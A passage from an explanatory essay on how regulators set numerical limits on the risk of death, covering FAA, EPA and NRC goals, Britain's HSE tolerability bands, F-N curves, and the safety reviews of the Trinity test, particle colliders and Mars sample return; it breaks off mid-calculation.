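To find the risk to a person, one has to add up the types of failure again and multiply by the hours that the person flies. A passenger who flies 50 hours a year for 70 years spends 3,500 hours in the air. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year for 30 years spends 24,000. If every type of failure were exactly at the limit, and every such failure killed everyone on board, their risks would be:

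Passenger: 3,500 × 10⁻⁷ = 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 2,900

Pilot: 24,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 2.4 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 400

The limit that sounds strictest, one in a billion, would in principle allow a pilot a larger risk than OSHA's benchmark of 1 in 1,000, even before counting bad weather and human error. Real airliners are much safer than this limit requires.

| Limit | Figure | What the figure measures |
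|---|---|---|
| OSHA's benchmark | 10⁻³ | Risk from one substance over a 45-year working life |
| EPA's presumed upper limit | 10⁻⁴ | Lifetime cancer risk of the person most exposed to a source |
| M7 guideline | 10⁻⁵ | Lifetime cancer risk from one impurity in a medicine |
| EPA's goal for most people | 10⁻⁶ | Lifetime cancer risk from a source |
| CPSC guidelines | 10⁻⁶ | Lifetime cancer risk from a carcinogen in a product |
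| FAA's limit | 10⁻⁹ | Probability of one type of catastrophic failure per flight hour |

### What agencies did in 132 cases

Written limits do not show how often agencies act on them. Travis and colleagues looked for a pattern in what the agencies had done. To learn what level of risk led an agency to act, they collected the estimates officials had at the time of each decision and took them at face value. Where they could, they recorded the risk to the most exposed person before any new regulation, the number of people exposed and the expected number of cancers.

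In decisions about the general public, agencies had acted only once on an individual lifetime risk below 1 in a million, and the agency was the FDA. Across 58 decisions with exposed populations of 9,700 to 230 million, Travis and colleagues found no strong link between the number of people exposed, taken alone, and the likelihood of regulation.

Comparing individual risk with population risk made the pattern clearer. The individual risk above which agencies always acted fell as the expected number of cancers rose, and so did the risk below which they never acted.

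| | Few expected cancers | Risk spread across the whole U.S. population |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies always acted above | 4 in 1,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Agencies never acted below | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

In an example from the first column, the EPA declined to regulate radioactive emissions from plants that process phosphorus. The most exposed neighbour had a lifetime risk of about 1 in 1,000, but the agency expected very few deaths. It wrote that if it had considered individual risk alone, "this relatively high risk might well have led to a decision to regulate". The agencies were evidently not enforcing a fixed limit on individual risk, because such a limit would not depend on how many other people were in danger.

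Travis and colleagues also had cost figures for regulating 23 chemicals. Between the two thresholds, agencies regulated when saving a life cost less than $2 million and did not when it cost more. Above the upper threshold, they regulated regardless of cost. The EPA's refusal in 1989 to spend $130 million per cancer on storage vessels fits this pattern.

The evidence has some weak points. Travis and colleagues had no data on small, high-risk groups of the public, so they used 19 workplace decisions instead, assuming that the public should get at least as much protection as workers. Only six of the decisions behind the two thresholds dated from before 1980, so the pattern mostly reflects decisions under the Reagan administration. Before 1980, agencies had generally agreed on a de minimis level of 1 in a million for any population, but the more lenient figure of 1 in 10,000 for small groups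 came from decisions after 1983.

Regulation usually did not bring a risk down to 1 in a million. The National Academies cite a 1988 follow-up study by Travis and Holly Hattemer-Frey of the risks that remained after regulation. The remaining lifetime risk was above 1 in a million for 70% of the carcinogens and above 1 in 10,000 for 30%.

### Consistent decisions, inconsistent limits

Travis and colleagues were surprised by how consistent the agencies were. But eight years later, Sadowitz and Graham surveyed the limits in American laws and regulations and found figures from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million, with no coherent method behind them. The EPA advised householders to act on radon, a natural radioactive gas, at a lifetime risk of about 1 in 100. At abandoned waste sites, it accepted risks from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. It classified waste as hazardous if chemicals leaching from it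 created a risk above 1 in 100,000, but a company that wanted its waste taken off the list had to show a risk below 1 in a million. For carcinogens in drinking water, the official goal was zero, while the enforceable limit depended on what treatment could achieve.

Differences between the laws did not explain all of this, since most of the laws gave no number. Sadowitz and Graham thought that strong personalities and bureaucratic pressures had mattered at least as much as instructions from Congress.

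The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Sadowitz and Graham compared only the permitted risks, which vary enormously. Travis and colleagues also considered expected deaths and the cost of preventing them, and found a pattern in much of the variation. Sadowitz and Graham thought it unrealistic to look for one number that would suit every case, because officials also consider how many people are exposed, how good the evidence is and what reducing the risk would cost.

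## Nuclear plants: the American safety goals and the British limits of tolerability

The worst reactor accidents had hardly ever happened, so nuclear regulators could not look up how many people they kill each year. Until the mid-1970s, American officials relied instead on engineering rules, under which designers assumed that certain serious accidents would occur and showed that the plant could contain them. Before 1975 nobody had a method for calculating a reactor's overall risk, so officials had never put a number on the risk they were accepting. After the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, investigators in two official inquiries told the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, to explain more clearly how safe a plant had to be. The NRC recounts this history in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety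 Goal Policy* (2025).

### Starr's comparison with everyday risks

Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the electricity industry, wanted to base the limit on risks that people already accept. In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1981), Starr proposed two levels for the risk a plant imposes on one person. The upper bound was about 1 in 10,000 a year, roughly equal to the routine risks of living. The lower level, a target for designers, was 1 in 100 million a year, which Starr estimated was about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards.

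The gap between the two levels was a margin for error, because engineers could only calculate a reactor's risk from its design and might be badly wrong. If they designed a plant to meet the target but underestimated its risk by a factor of 1,000, the true risk would be 1 in 100,000 a year, still a tenth of the upper bound.

Starr expected the owners' financial interests to provide much of the public's protection, since an accident that endangers the neighbours usually also wrecks an expensive plant. The NRC would still have to require features that protect only the public, such as a containment building and a remote site. It would also have to check that companies actually acted in their own interest.

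Starr's upper bound is hard to defend as a level of risk that people have accepted. Someone who takes a 1-in-10,000 risk by driving gets the use of a car, and doesn't by doing so agree to an equal risk from a reactor. If all 230 million Americans of the time had borne a risk at the upper bound, 23,000 would have died each year, compared with two or three at the design target.

Other proposals from the same years were also numerical. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, suggested limiting the risk to the most exposed person to 1 in 100,000 a year. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed a pair of levels for each kind of risk, with extra weight for accidents that kill many people. Even a plant that met these levels would have to make further improvements if they cost less than $1 million for each delayed cancer death prevented, or $5 million for each early death prevented.

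### The safety goals of 1986

The NRC continued to compare nuclear risk with other risks but chose different numbers. After a first proposal in 1982 and a two-year trial, it adopted two qualitative goals. The first is that individuals near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health". The second is that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of generating electricity by competing technologies, and should not add significantly to other risks.

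Two numerical objectives define what counts as significant:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Turning these percentages into annual risks takes one multiplication each. What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* explains the figure for prompt death as a thousandth of the accidental death rate. With a background risk of about 5 in 10,000 a year from accidents and 2 in 1,000 from cancer, the results are:

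Prompt death: 0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or 1 in 2 million

Cancer death: 0.001 × 2 × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or 1 in 500,000

An industry guide for advanced reactors, which the NRC endorsed in 2020, uses both figures.

Over 70 years, the NRC's cancer figure amounts to a risk of about 1 in 7,000. The NRC considers this risk insignificant, but it is about 140 times the FDA's figure of one in a million for residues in meat. The real difference is larger, because the FDA's figure is a cautious upper estimate of the chance of getting cancer, while the NRC's is an average estimate of the chance of dying from it.

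The Commission did not derive the 0.1% ratio but said it was low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. As with the FDA's figure, a risk at the limit is meant to be clearly small, and exceeding it does not show that anyone has been wronged.

The percentage also ties a reactor's permitted risk to unrelated dangers. If safer cars and homes halved the rate of accidental death, the reactor's permitted risk of prompt death would also halve.

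Although the second goal is about society, neither number limits the total deaths a plant may cause. The NRC's advisers pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective limits individual risk, because the number of people nearby does not affect it. A plant with a million people within ten miles could cause an expected two cancer deaths a year and still meet the objective. The trial version of the policy left out sabotage because the Commission had no basis for measuring the risk.

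### What the goals require of a plant

In 1990 the Commission directed its staff to use the safety goals in a general way, to judge whether the regulations were strict enough, and "not to make specific licensing decisions". A licence depends on whether the plant gives the public "adequate protection". The law does not define that phrase, and the Commission saw no need for a general definition. It presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it complies with the regulations.

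The Commission kept the numbers out of licences partly because it thought risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as a legal standard. It held this view even though the estimates it had reviewed for a sample of plants showed lower risks than the goals required.

The goals have more influence when the NRC considers ordering improvements to an existing plant beyond what adequate protection requires. Staff first check whether the change would reduce risk enough to matter, using thresholds based on the goals, and then compare its costs and benefits. In the first check, they mostly use the probability of an accident, which is easier to calculate than a neighbour's risk of death. Their benchmark for severe damage to the reactor core is 1 in 10,000 per year of operation.

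That benchmark is 200 times the goal for prompt death, but the two are compatible, because most people near a damaged reactor would survive. Suppose the containment fails in one in ten cases of core damage. The chance of a large early release of radioactivity is then 1 in 100,000 a year, which NRC staff considered low enough to meet the goal for prompt death. The implied chance that a release kills an average person within a mile is about 5%:

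10⁻⁴ (core damage) × 0.1 (containment fails) × 0.05 (person dies) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year

Anyone who applies "the nuclear standard" to another technology, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has done for AI, has to choose whether to limit the probability of an accident or the risk to an individual.

The safety goal policy has stayed the same since 1986, but the licensing rules are changing. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that the NRC completed a new licensing route for advanced reactors in March 2026, after revising an earlier proposal on health objectives. Under the new rule, applicants propose their own targets and measures of overall risk, according to Mondaq's *Navigating nuclear what part 53 previews for future rulemakings*.

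### "Below regulatory concern"

The NRC also tried and failed to set a formal de minimis level for radiation. The attempt grew partly out of a dispute over gemstones that sellers wanted to treat with radiation. According to the *Chronology of the Development of the NRC's "Below Regulatory Concern" Policy* from Representative George Miller's office, NRC staff objected that this was a frivolous use of radiation and violated a 1965 policy on consumer products. The commissioners disagreed, and in late 1987 the agency began work on a general policy.

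The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published *Below Regulatory Concern; Policy Statement* in July 1990. The statement dealt with materials so weakly radioactive that they did not need the same controls as more radioactive ones. Members of Congress objected within days. *Below Regulatory Concern*, a law review article, quotes Senator George Mitchell, who called the policy unsound and said the NRC should not be able to override states that wanted to protect their residents more strictly.

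The Commission suspended the policy indefinitely in 1991. Congress revoked it in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, along with an earlier statement from 1986, and the NRC (1993) formally withdrew both the following August.

The NRC's experience fits the National Academies' warning about how the public might see a formal de minimis rule. The staff's objection to the gemstones raises another difficulty for any such rule, because they thought even a small dose needed a worthwhile purpose, while a de minimis rule lets a regulator ignore the purpose once the dose is low enough.

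### The American proposal to drop ALARA

For about fifty years, American rules have required operators to keep radiation doses below the legal maximum and then reduce them further, to a level "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). This requirement is the American counterpart of the British ALARP, and it rests on the same linear model of cancer risk that Hutt favoured for carcinogens in food.

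In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and the ALARA requirement. The NRC responded in July 2026 by proposing to replace ALARA in its regulations with specified precautions that become stricter as doses approach the limit. The agency argues that ALARA is too subjective and leads to excessive caution at very low doses, and it expects the change to save the industry about $9.5 million a year. In a call with reporters described in Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh asked "What's reasonable?" and said that designers of new reactors were trying to hit a moving target.

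Nieh also said that the dose limits for workers and the public would not change. The proposal would keep the numbers but let workers exceed certain annual limits if their total dose over several years stayed low enough, and it would let the NRC grant exceptions to the public limits case by case.

The health effect depends on what operators do once they no longer have to keep reducing doses. Pappas (2026) warns in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that people near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that Nieh expects little change at existing large reactors. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, McDermott adds, and the NRC expected to finish its own rule within months. In late August the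 NRC was still preparing to abandon the requirement, according to Brumfiel (2026) in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule*.

Some experts have used the president's order to call for a new "below regulatory concern" threshold that would apply across federal agencies. Such a threshold would revive the idea Congress rejected in 1992.

### The British bands

Britain has kept the duty to keep reducing risk and combined it with a numerical upper limit. HSE, which then licensed nuclear power stations, set out this approach for them in a 1988 document. It later republished the document and noted that regulators were applying the same philosophy to other major industrial risks, though not always with the same limits. In 2001, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the framework to all the hazards HSE regulates.

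HSE divides risks into three bands. An annual risk of death below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, one above 1 in 10,000 for the public (1 in 1,000 for workers) is unacceptable, and anything in between is tolerable.

HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". It calls a risk tolerable when people are willing to live with it for its benefits and are confident that it is worth taking and properly controlled. This does not mean everyone would agree to have the risk imposed on them.

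Suppose that each of the 500 people living near a reactor has a 3-in-10,000 chance per year of dying because of it. This is three times the British upper limit for the public, which puts the reactor in the highest of the three bands. The operator would have to make it safer or close it, however useful its electricity.

New cooling equipment then brings the risk down to 2 in 100,000, which is in the tolerable band, so the operator has to consider further improvements. A filter would halve the remaining risk over the 30 years the plant has left to run:

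500 people × 10⁻⁵ a year × 30 years = 0.15 deaths prevented

To compare this with the cost, the operator needs a value of a statistical life, the amount of money policymakers assign to preventing one expected death. At an illustrative £2 million, the filter's benefit is £300,000. If the filter costs £400,000, the operator should install it, because a cost only a third above the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. If it costs £10 million, about 33 times the benefit, the operator can leave it out, and the risk stays at 2 in 100,000.

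Years later, a redesign cuts the risk to 5 in 10 million. This puts the reactor in the lowest band, where HSE would not usually ask for further reductions. The operator would still have to maintain the safety equipment and watch for any change in the risk.

That final figure equals the American goal for prompt death. The next table lists the American and British levels in order, assuming a person lives near an operating plant for 70 years.

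| Level | Risk per year | Risk over 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| Starr's upper bound | 10⁻⁴ | 7 × 10⁻³ |
| HSE's upper limit for the public | 10⁻⁴ | 7 × 10⁻³ |
| NRC goal for cancer death | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| HSE's de minimis level | 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| NRC goal for prompt death | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Starr's design target | 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |

The American goals are close to the British de minimis level, but the NRC has never set an upper limit like Britain's, a risk of death from a reactor accident above which it would not license a plant. A plant whose cancer risk was ten times the American goal would still be well inside Britain's tolerable band.

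### HSE's three criteria

Unlike most regulatory texts, HSE's 2001 document gives an ethical basis for its limits. It describes three criteria that regulators use. The equity-based criterion is that every person has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, this means a maximum risk that nobody should have to bear, whatever the benefits to others. The utility-based criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents, and regulators can weight the comparison towards safety. The technology-based criterion is met when the operator controls the risk with the best available equipment and management.

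Each of these three approaches would give strange results if a regulator used it alone. A regulator who only compared costs and benefits could let a few people live in great danger because protecting them was expensive. One who only required the best equipment might demand it for a trivial risk, or accept a terrible risk because no better equipment existed. A fixed limit on risk avoids the worst outcomes for individuals but doesn't require a plant to become safer once its risk is below that limit.

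HSE's framework combines the equity, utility and technology criteria. The upper limit comes from the equity criterion. ALARP comes from the utility criterion, with the balance of costs and benefits weighted towards safety. In line with the technology criterion, HSE expects operators to follow good practice as a minimum, regardless of their risk estimates.

The British limit presented as protecting a person's rights is therefore 1 in 10,000 a year, a hundred times the better-known figure of 1 in a million. This protection is less absolute than the word "unconditional" suggests, because HSE allows exceptions to the limit and permits ten times as much risk for workers as for the public. A right to protection could allow for that difference if workers consent to the extra risk or receive something in return, but the level of protection would then depend on more than the size of the risk.

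HSE has since moved the 2001 document to the National Archives. According to its guidance page, updated in June 2025, HSE is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and republishing the tolerability framework as web pages, but does not intend to change the principles.

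## Accidents that kill many, and experiments feared to end the world

Suppose two chemical plants each have a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of an explosion that would kill all their neighbours. One has 5,000 neighbours and the other has five, but each neighbour of either plant faces a risk at Britain's upper limit for a member of the public. To treat the plants differently, a regulator needs a second limit that depends on how many people an accident could kill.

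In practice, the prospect of many deaths often matters more than the limit on individual risk. HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite", partly because most British industries keep risks well below them, and partly because wider public concern about a hazard often influences the decision far more.

### Plotting frequency against deaths

Regulators usually describe societal risk with a graph called an F-N curve, where F is the frequency of accidents and N the number of deaths. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* lists it as one of the two usual results of a quantitative risk analysis, along with a map of individual risk. To draw the curve, an analyst lists the accidents that could happen at a site and estimates how often each would occur and how many people it would kill. For each N, the analyst then adds up the frequencies of all accidents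 that would kill N people or more. The table shows this calculation for an invented site with three possible accidents.

| Deaths (N) | Frequency of this accident | Frequency of N or more deaths (F) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1.05 × 10⁻³ a year |
| 60 | 1 in 20,000 a year | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ a year |
| 400 | 1 in 500,000 a year | 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year |

The regulator draws a limit on the same graph and checks whether the site's curve rises above it.

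Britain has published only one point for such a limit. HSE considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from a study of the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk there, and after some improvements ministers judged it just tolerable.

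To turn the point into a line, one has to decide how much rarer a larger accident must be. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, assumed that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. The Dutch criterion was steeper, requiring it to be a hundred times rarer:

British line: F = 10⁻² / N a year

Dutch line: F = 10⁻³ / N² a year

The hypothetical site meets the British limit but not the Dutch one. Its expected rate of accidents that kill 60 or more people is about one in 19,000 years. The British limit allows one such accident in 6,000 years, and the Dutch limit allows one in 3.6 million years.

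The British line gives every death equal weight. A 1-in-5,000 chance of killing 50 people and a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing 1,000 both come to 0.01 expected deaths a year, and both lie on the line. Under the Dutch line, one accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. It is disputed whether regulators should give large accidents this extra weight. HSE noted in its guidance that recent research had questioned it, and told inspectors to rely on expected deaths.

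Neither line worked as a strict legal limit. At the time of the guidance, HSE's policy was not to enforce improvements for purely societal risks. In the Netherlands, individual risk had a legal limit, but officials only had to compare societal risk with an "orientation value" and justify their decision, according to Omgevingsweb, a website on Dutch environmental law. The new Dutch environmental planning law no longer prescribes the F-N curve, according to *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* by NIPV, the Dutch public safety institute, but authorities must still consider the chance that an accident kills ten or more people. The government made the change because the curve did not fit how officials and residents thought about danger, according to NIPV's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet*. Authorities now work with maps of the areas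 that a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could reach.

### Extending the lines to eight billion deaths

As an exercise, one can extend both lines until N is the whole human population.

| Deaths (N) | British line, per year | Dutch line, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 8 billion | about 10⁻¹² | about 10⁻²³ |

The bottom row cannot serve as a limit on extinction risk. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Eight billion deaths is 160 million times the number at the British reference point. When the two lines are extended that far, the result depends almost entirely on the assumed slope, and they differ by a factor of about 80 billion. Both lines also apply to one site at a time, so they don't limit the combined risk from all the activities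 that might threaten everyone.

On either line, the permitted probability falls at least as fast as the number of deaths rises. A regulator who follows this rule and accepts a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that kills ten people cannot accept the same chance of extinction. HSE also believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood".

Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths avoids the need to choose a slope. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then counts as 8,000 expected deaths, an average over a million imagined cases in which everyone dies once and nobody dies the rest of the time. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström gives this figure serious weight. He does not call such a risk forbidden on that basis alone, because decision theorists still disagree about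 multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. If people who would otherwise live in the future are also counted, the same risk comes to 10 billion expected deaths, based on an estimate of 10¹⁶ possible future people that Häggström takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

### The Trinity test

Physicists had to judge a risk of this kind when they built the atomic bomb. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a group at Berkeley whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could make nitrogen in the air fuse and ignite the atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, later head of the laboratory's theoretical division, did a first calculation. He recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely" in an interview Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

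Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller then worked through the problem in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Fusion in the air would sustain itself only if it released energy faster than the hot air radiated it away. Where the physicists lacked measurements, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react every time they collide. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at roughly 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. Bethe (1946) estimated that an atomic bomb heated the surrounding air to only about a million degrees, and called the bombs safe "by enormous margins".

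The report gives no probability of ignition. It mentions a remote chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way than the calculation allowed for, and ends by calling further work "highly desirable". *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) dates the report to August 1946, after the project had exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test of July 1945. The ending is therefore poor evidence of what the physicists believed on the day of the test, although Häggström presents it as a warning that the project ignored. Bethe said the question was settled before the test.

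The famous figure of "approximately three in one million" appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton in a Sunday magazine. By Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been higher than that, and calculation showed it to be slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

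Bethe rejected the story in 1976, writing that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He thought Buck had misunderstood Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. However, the physicist Adrian Kent infers in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that Compton probably did say what Buck reported, because he apparently never corrected the article, although it made him look willing to gamble with everyone's life.

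Even if Compton had such a limit in mind, little evidence suggests that it governed the decision. The calculations compared energy gained with energy lost, and Kent found no basis in the report for deriving a probability. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head", and told Horgan that Compton never saw the later calculations. The figure is therefore weak evidence even of what one senior scientist would have accepted in wartime.

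The physicists might have used the wrong reaction rates or overlooked another way for air or water to burn. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, checked for both errors in 1975. Its scientists simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air, using reaction rates far above the measured ones. The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the bomb. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, concluded that a self-sustaining reaction in the air or sea was "completely impossible".

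### The colliders

In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island prepared to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), people wrote to *Scientific American* to ask whether the machine might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but he mentioned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of a new form of matter. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might convert the ordinary matter it touched into more of the same, until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek thought such a disaster "not plausible". According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), his reply was meant to reassure but seems to have started the larger scare.

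Wilczek then reviewed the danger with three physicists from MIT and Yale, including Jaffe and Busza. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* gave two kinds of argument. The first was theoretical. A strangelet disaster could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to matter, the lumps were negatively charged, and the collider could make them. Physicists thought each of these conditions unlikely.

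The second argument was that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years, and if such collisions often made dangerous strangelets, one of them would have destroyed it. The number of past collisions therefore puts an upper bound on the risk from the collider's planned ten years of operation. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz did a similar calculation using stars in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999). A strangelet inside a star would cause something that looked like a supernova, and astronomers know roughly how often supernovae occur.

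Kent multiplied some of these bounds by the six billion people then alive. The table does the same for all of them.

| Source and assumptions | Upper bound over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues, least cautious | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, main result | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, intermediate | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

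These figures are upper bounds. The true risk may be zero, and Kent agrees that it is exactly zero if current theory is right. He objects to how the physicists described the bounds. In the first version of their paper, Jaffe and colleagues had a weaker bound of about 1 in 10,000 and wrote that it left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar, De Rújula and Heinz wrote that their bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But their bound is 2 × 10⁻⁸ for each ten years of running, and 500 million years is 50 million such periods. Since 50 million × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 1, the Earth's destruction at some point in that time could be likely without exceeding the bound.

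After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring descriptions and wrote that they did not attempt to decide what upper limit was acceptable. They relied on the theoretical arguments, which they considered sufficient by themselves. Kent believed the American government had approved the collider partly because of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to renew the approval after the revision. Nobody had set an acceptable probability before the decision.

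CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, went through the same process for its larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) found "no basis for any concerns" about new particles or forms of matter. It argued that any stable black holes the machine could make would grow too slowly to have any noticeable effect within the lifetime of the solar system, or else black holes of the same kind would already have destroyed astronomical bodies that still exist. By then, data from RHIC had strengthened the case against strangelets. The review's conclusions did not set an acceptable probability of disaster either.

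### How a safety argument can fail

The bounds from nature hold only if cosmic rays and colliders produce the same dangers. Jaffe and colleagues describe a strangelet that would decay in space before it reached a star, but last long enough to do damage on Earth. They consider it very unlikely, and object that nobody can set a limit on the risk if critics may assume physics as unfavorable as they like.

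The lunar bounds also rest on a weak statistical standard. Kent points out that they correspond to an average of one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime, and that the Moon would have had about a 37% chance of surviving at that rate. Ruling out a level of risk with 95% confidence requires an average of three, which makes each lunar bound three times higher.

Theoretical arguments can fail too. Wilczek had argued that present-day accelerators could not make black holes, but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions. Physicists still concluded that the colliders were safe, but they needed other arguments.

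A small chance that the argument is wrong can matter more than the probability the argument yields. Suppose a safety case puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, and that the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if it did. The overall risk is then:

0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁷

This is a hundred times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake. The reviewers would have to be nearly certain of their reasoning to show that the risk meets a limit as low as 10⁻¹².

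### Kent's limit

Kent wanted to know what probability of catastrophe could be acceptable, a question he thought nobody had seriously examined. He started from British policy on buried nuclear waste. The radiation protection board required the risk to the most exposed people to stay below 1 in 100,000 a year, and wanted operators to keep reducing it until it was below 1 in a million. The events in question would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent took five as a representative number. If a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing five people is the most that policy allows, and the permitted probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths, then:

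10⁻⁶ × 5 / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

Kent concluded that an acceptable risk of killing everyone should be far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If Earth had ten billion people at any one time for another billion years, and each lived for a century, extinction would also prevent 10¹⁷ future lives. That is about ten million times the present population, and counting those lives equally with present ones lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year.

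The calculation assumes that killing six billion people is at least six billion times as bad as killing one. Kent defends this by citing the standard principle in risk analysis that sensible people are averse to large losses. By this reasoning, a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of 120 people, and he thinks no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill that many. Álvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But without some such multiplication, it is hard to explain why a government should worry more about a risk to everyone than about the same risk to one person.

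Kent's starting point is easier to dispute. He used the level at which operators could stop making improvements, which is closer to a de minimis level than to an upper limit. The board's upper limit was ten times higher. The British line for industrial accidents also falls in proportion to the number of deaths, but it starts from a risk that ministers had found barely tolerable. As a result, it gives about 10⁻¹² for eight billion deaths, roughly a thousand times Kent's figure.

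Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a more lenient rule, the "asteroid test". An asteroid large enough to threaten human extinction hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Since humanity might survive the impact, the extinction risk from asteroids is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ a year, and an experiment would pass if its risk was below 10⁻⁹. Like the American nuclear safety goals, this test compares a new risk with existing ones. Kent objects that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one.

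Kent's limit is extremely strict, but the calculated risk of one collider hazard falls below it. Some physicists had wondered whether a violent collision could make empty space collapse into a more stable state, which would destroy everything. Jaffe and colleagues cite an estimate of 10⁴⁷ comparable natural collisions in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached us, compared with 2 × 10¹¹ planned at RHIC. The resulting upper bound on the risk is 2 × 10⁻³⁶, though any doubt about whether the collisions are comparable would matter far more than that number.

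### Samples from Mars

Rocks from Mars might carry living organisms, so space agencies have set a numerical target in advance for bringing them back. In 2012 a European Science Foundation panel advising the European Space Agency recommended that a mission have less than a one-in-a-million chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle of 0.01 micrometres or more. Earlier planners had used the same probability with a particle size of 0.2 micrometres. The panel reduced the size because biologists had found smaller particles that carry genes between microbes.

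The target limits the chance of a leak, which is very different from the chance of a catastrophe. For a leak to kill everyone, the particle would have to contain something alive, which would then have to survive on Earth, spread and prove lethal to all humans. Nobody knows these probabilities. If, purely for illustration, the chance of a living organism that could spread here were 1 in 1,000, and the chance that it would then kill everyone were also 1 in 1,000, the extinction risk would be:

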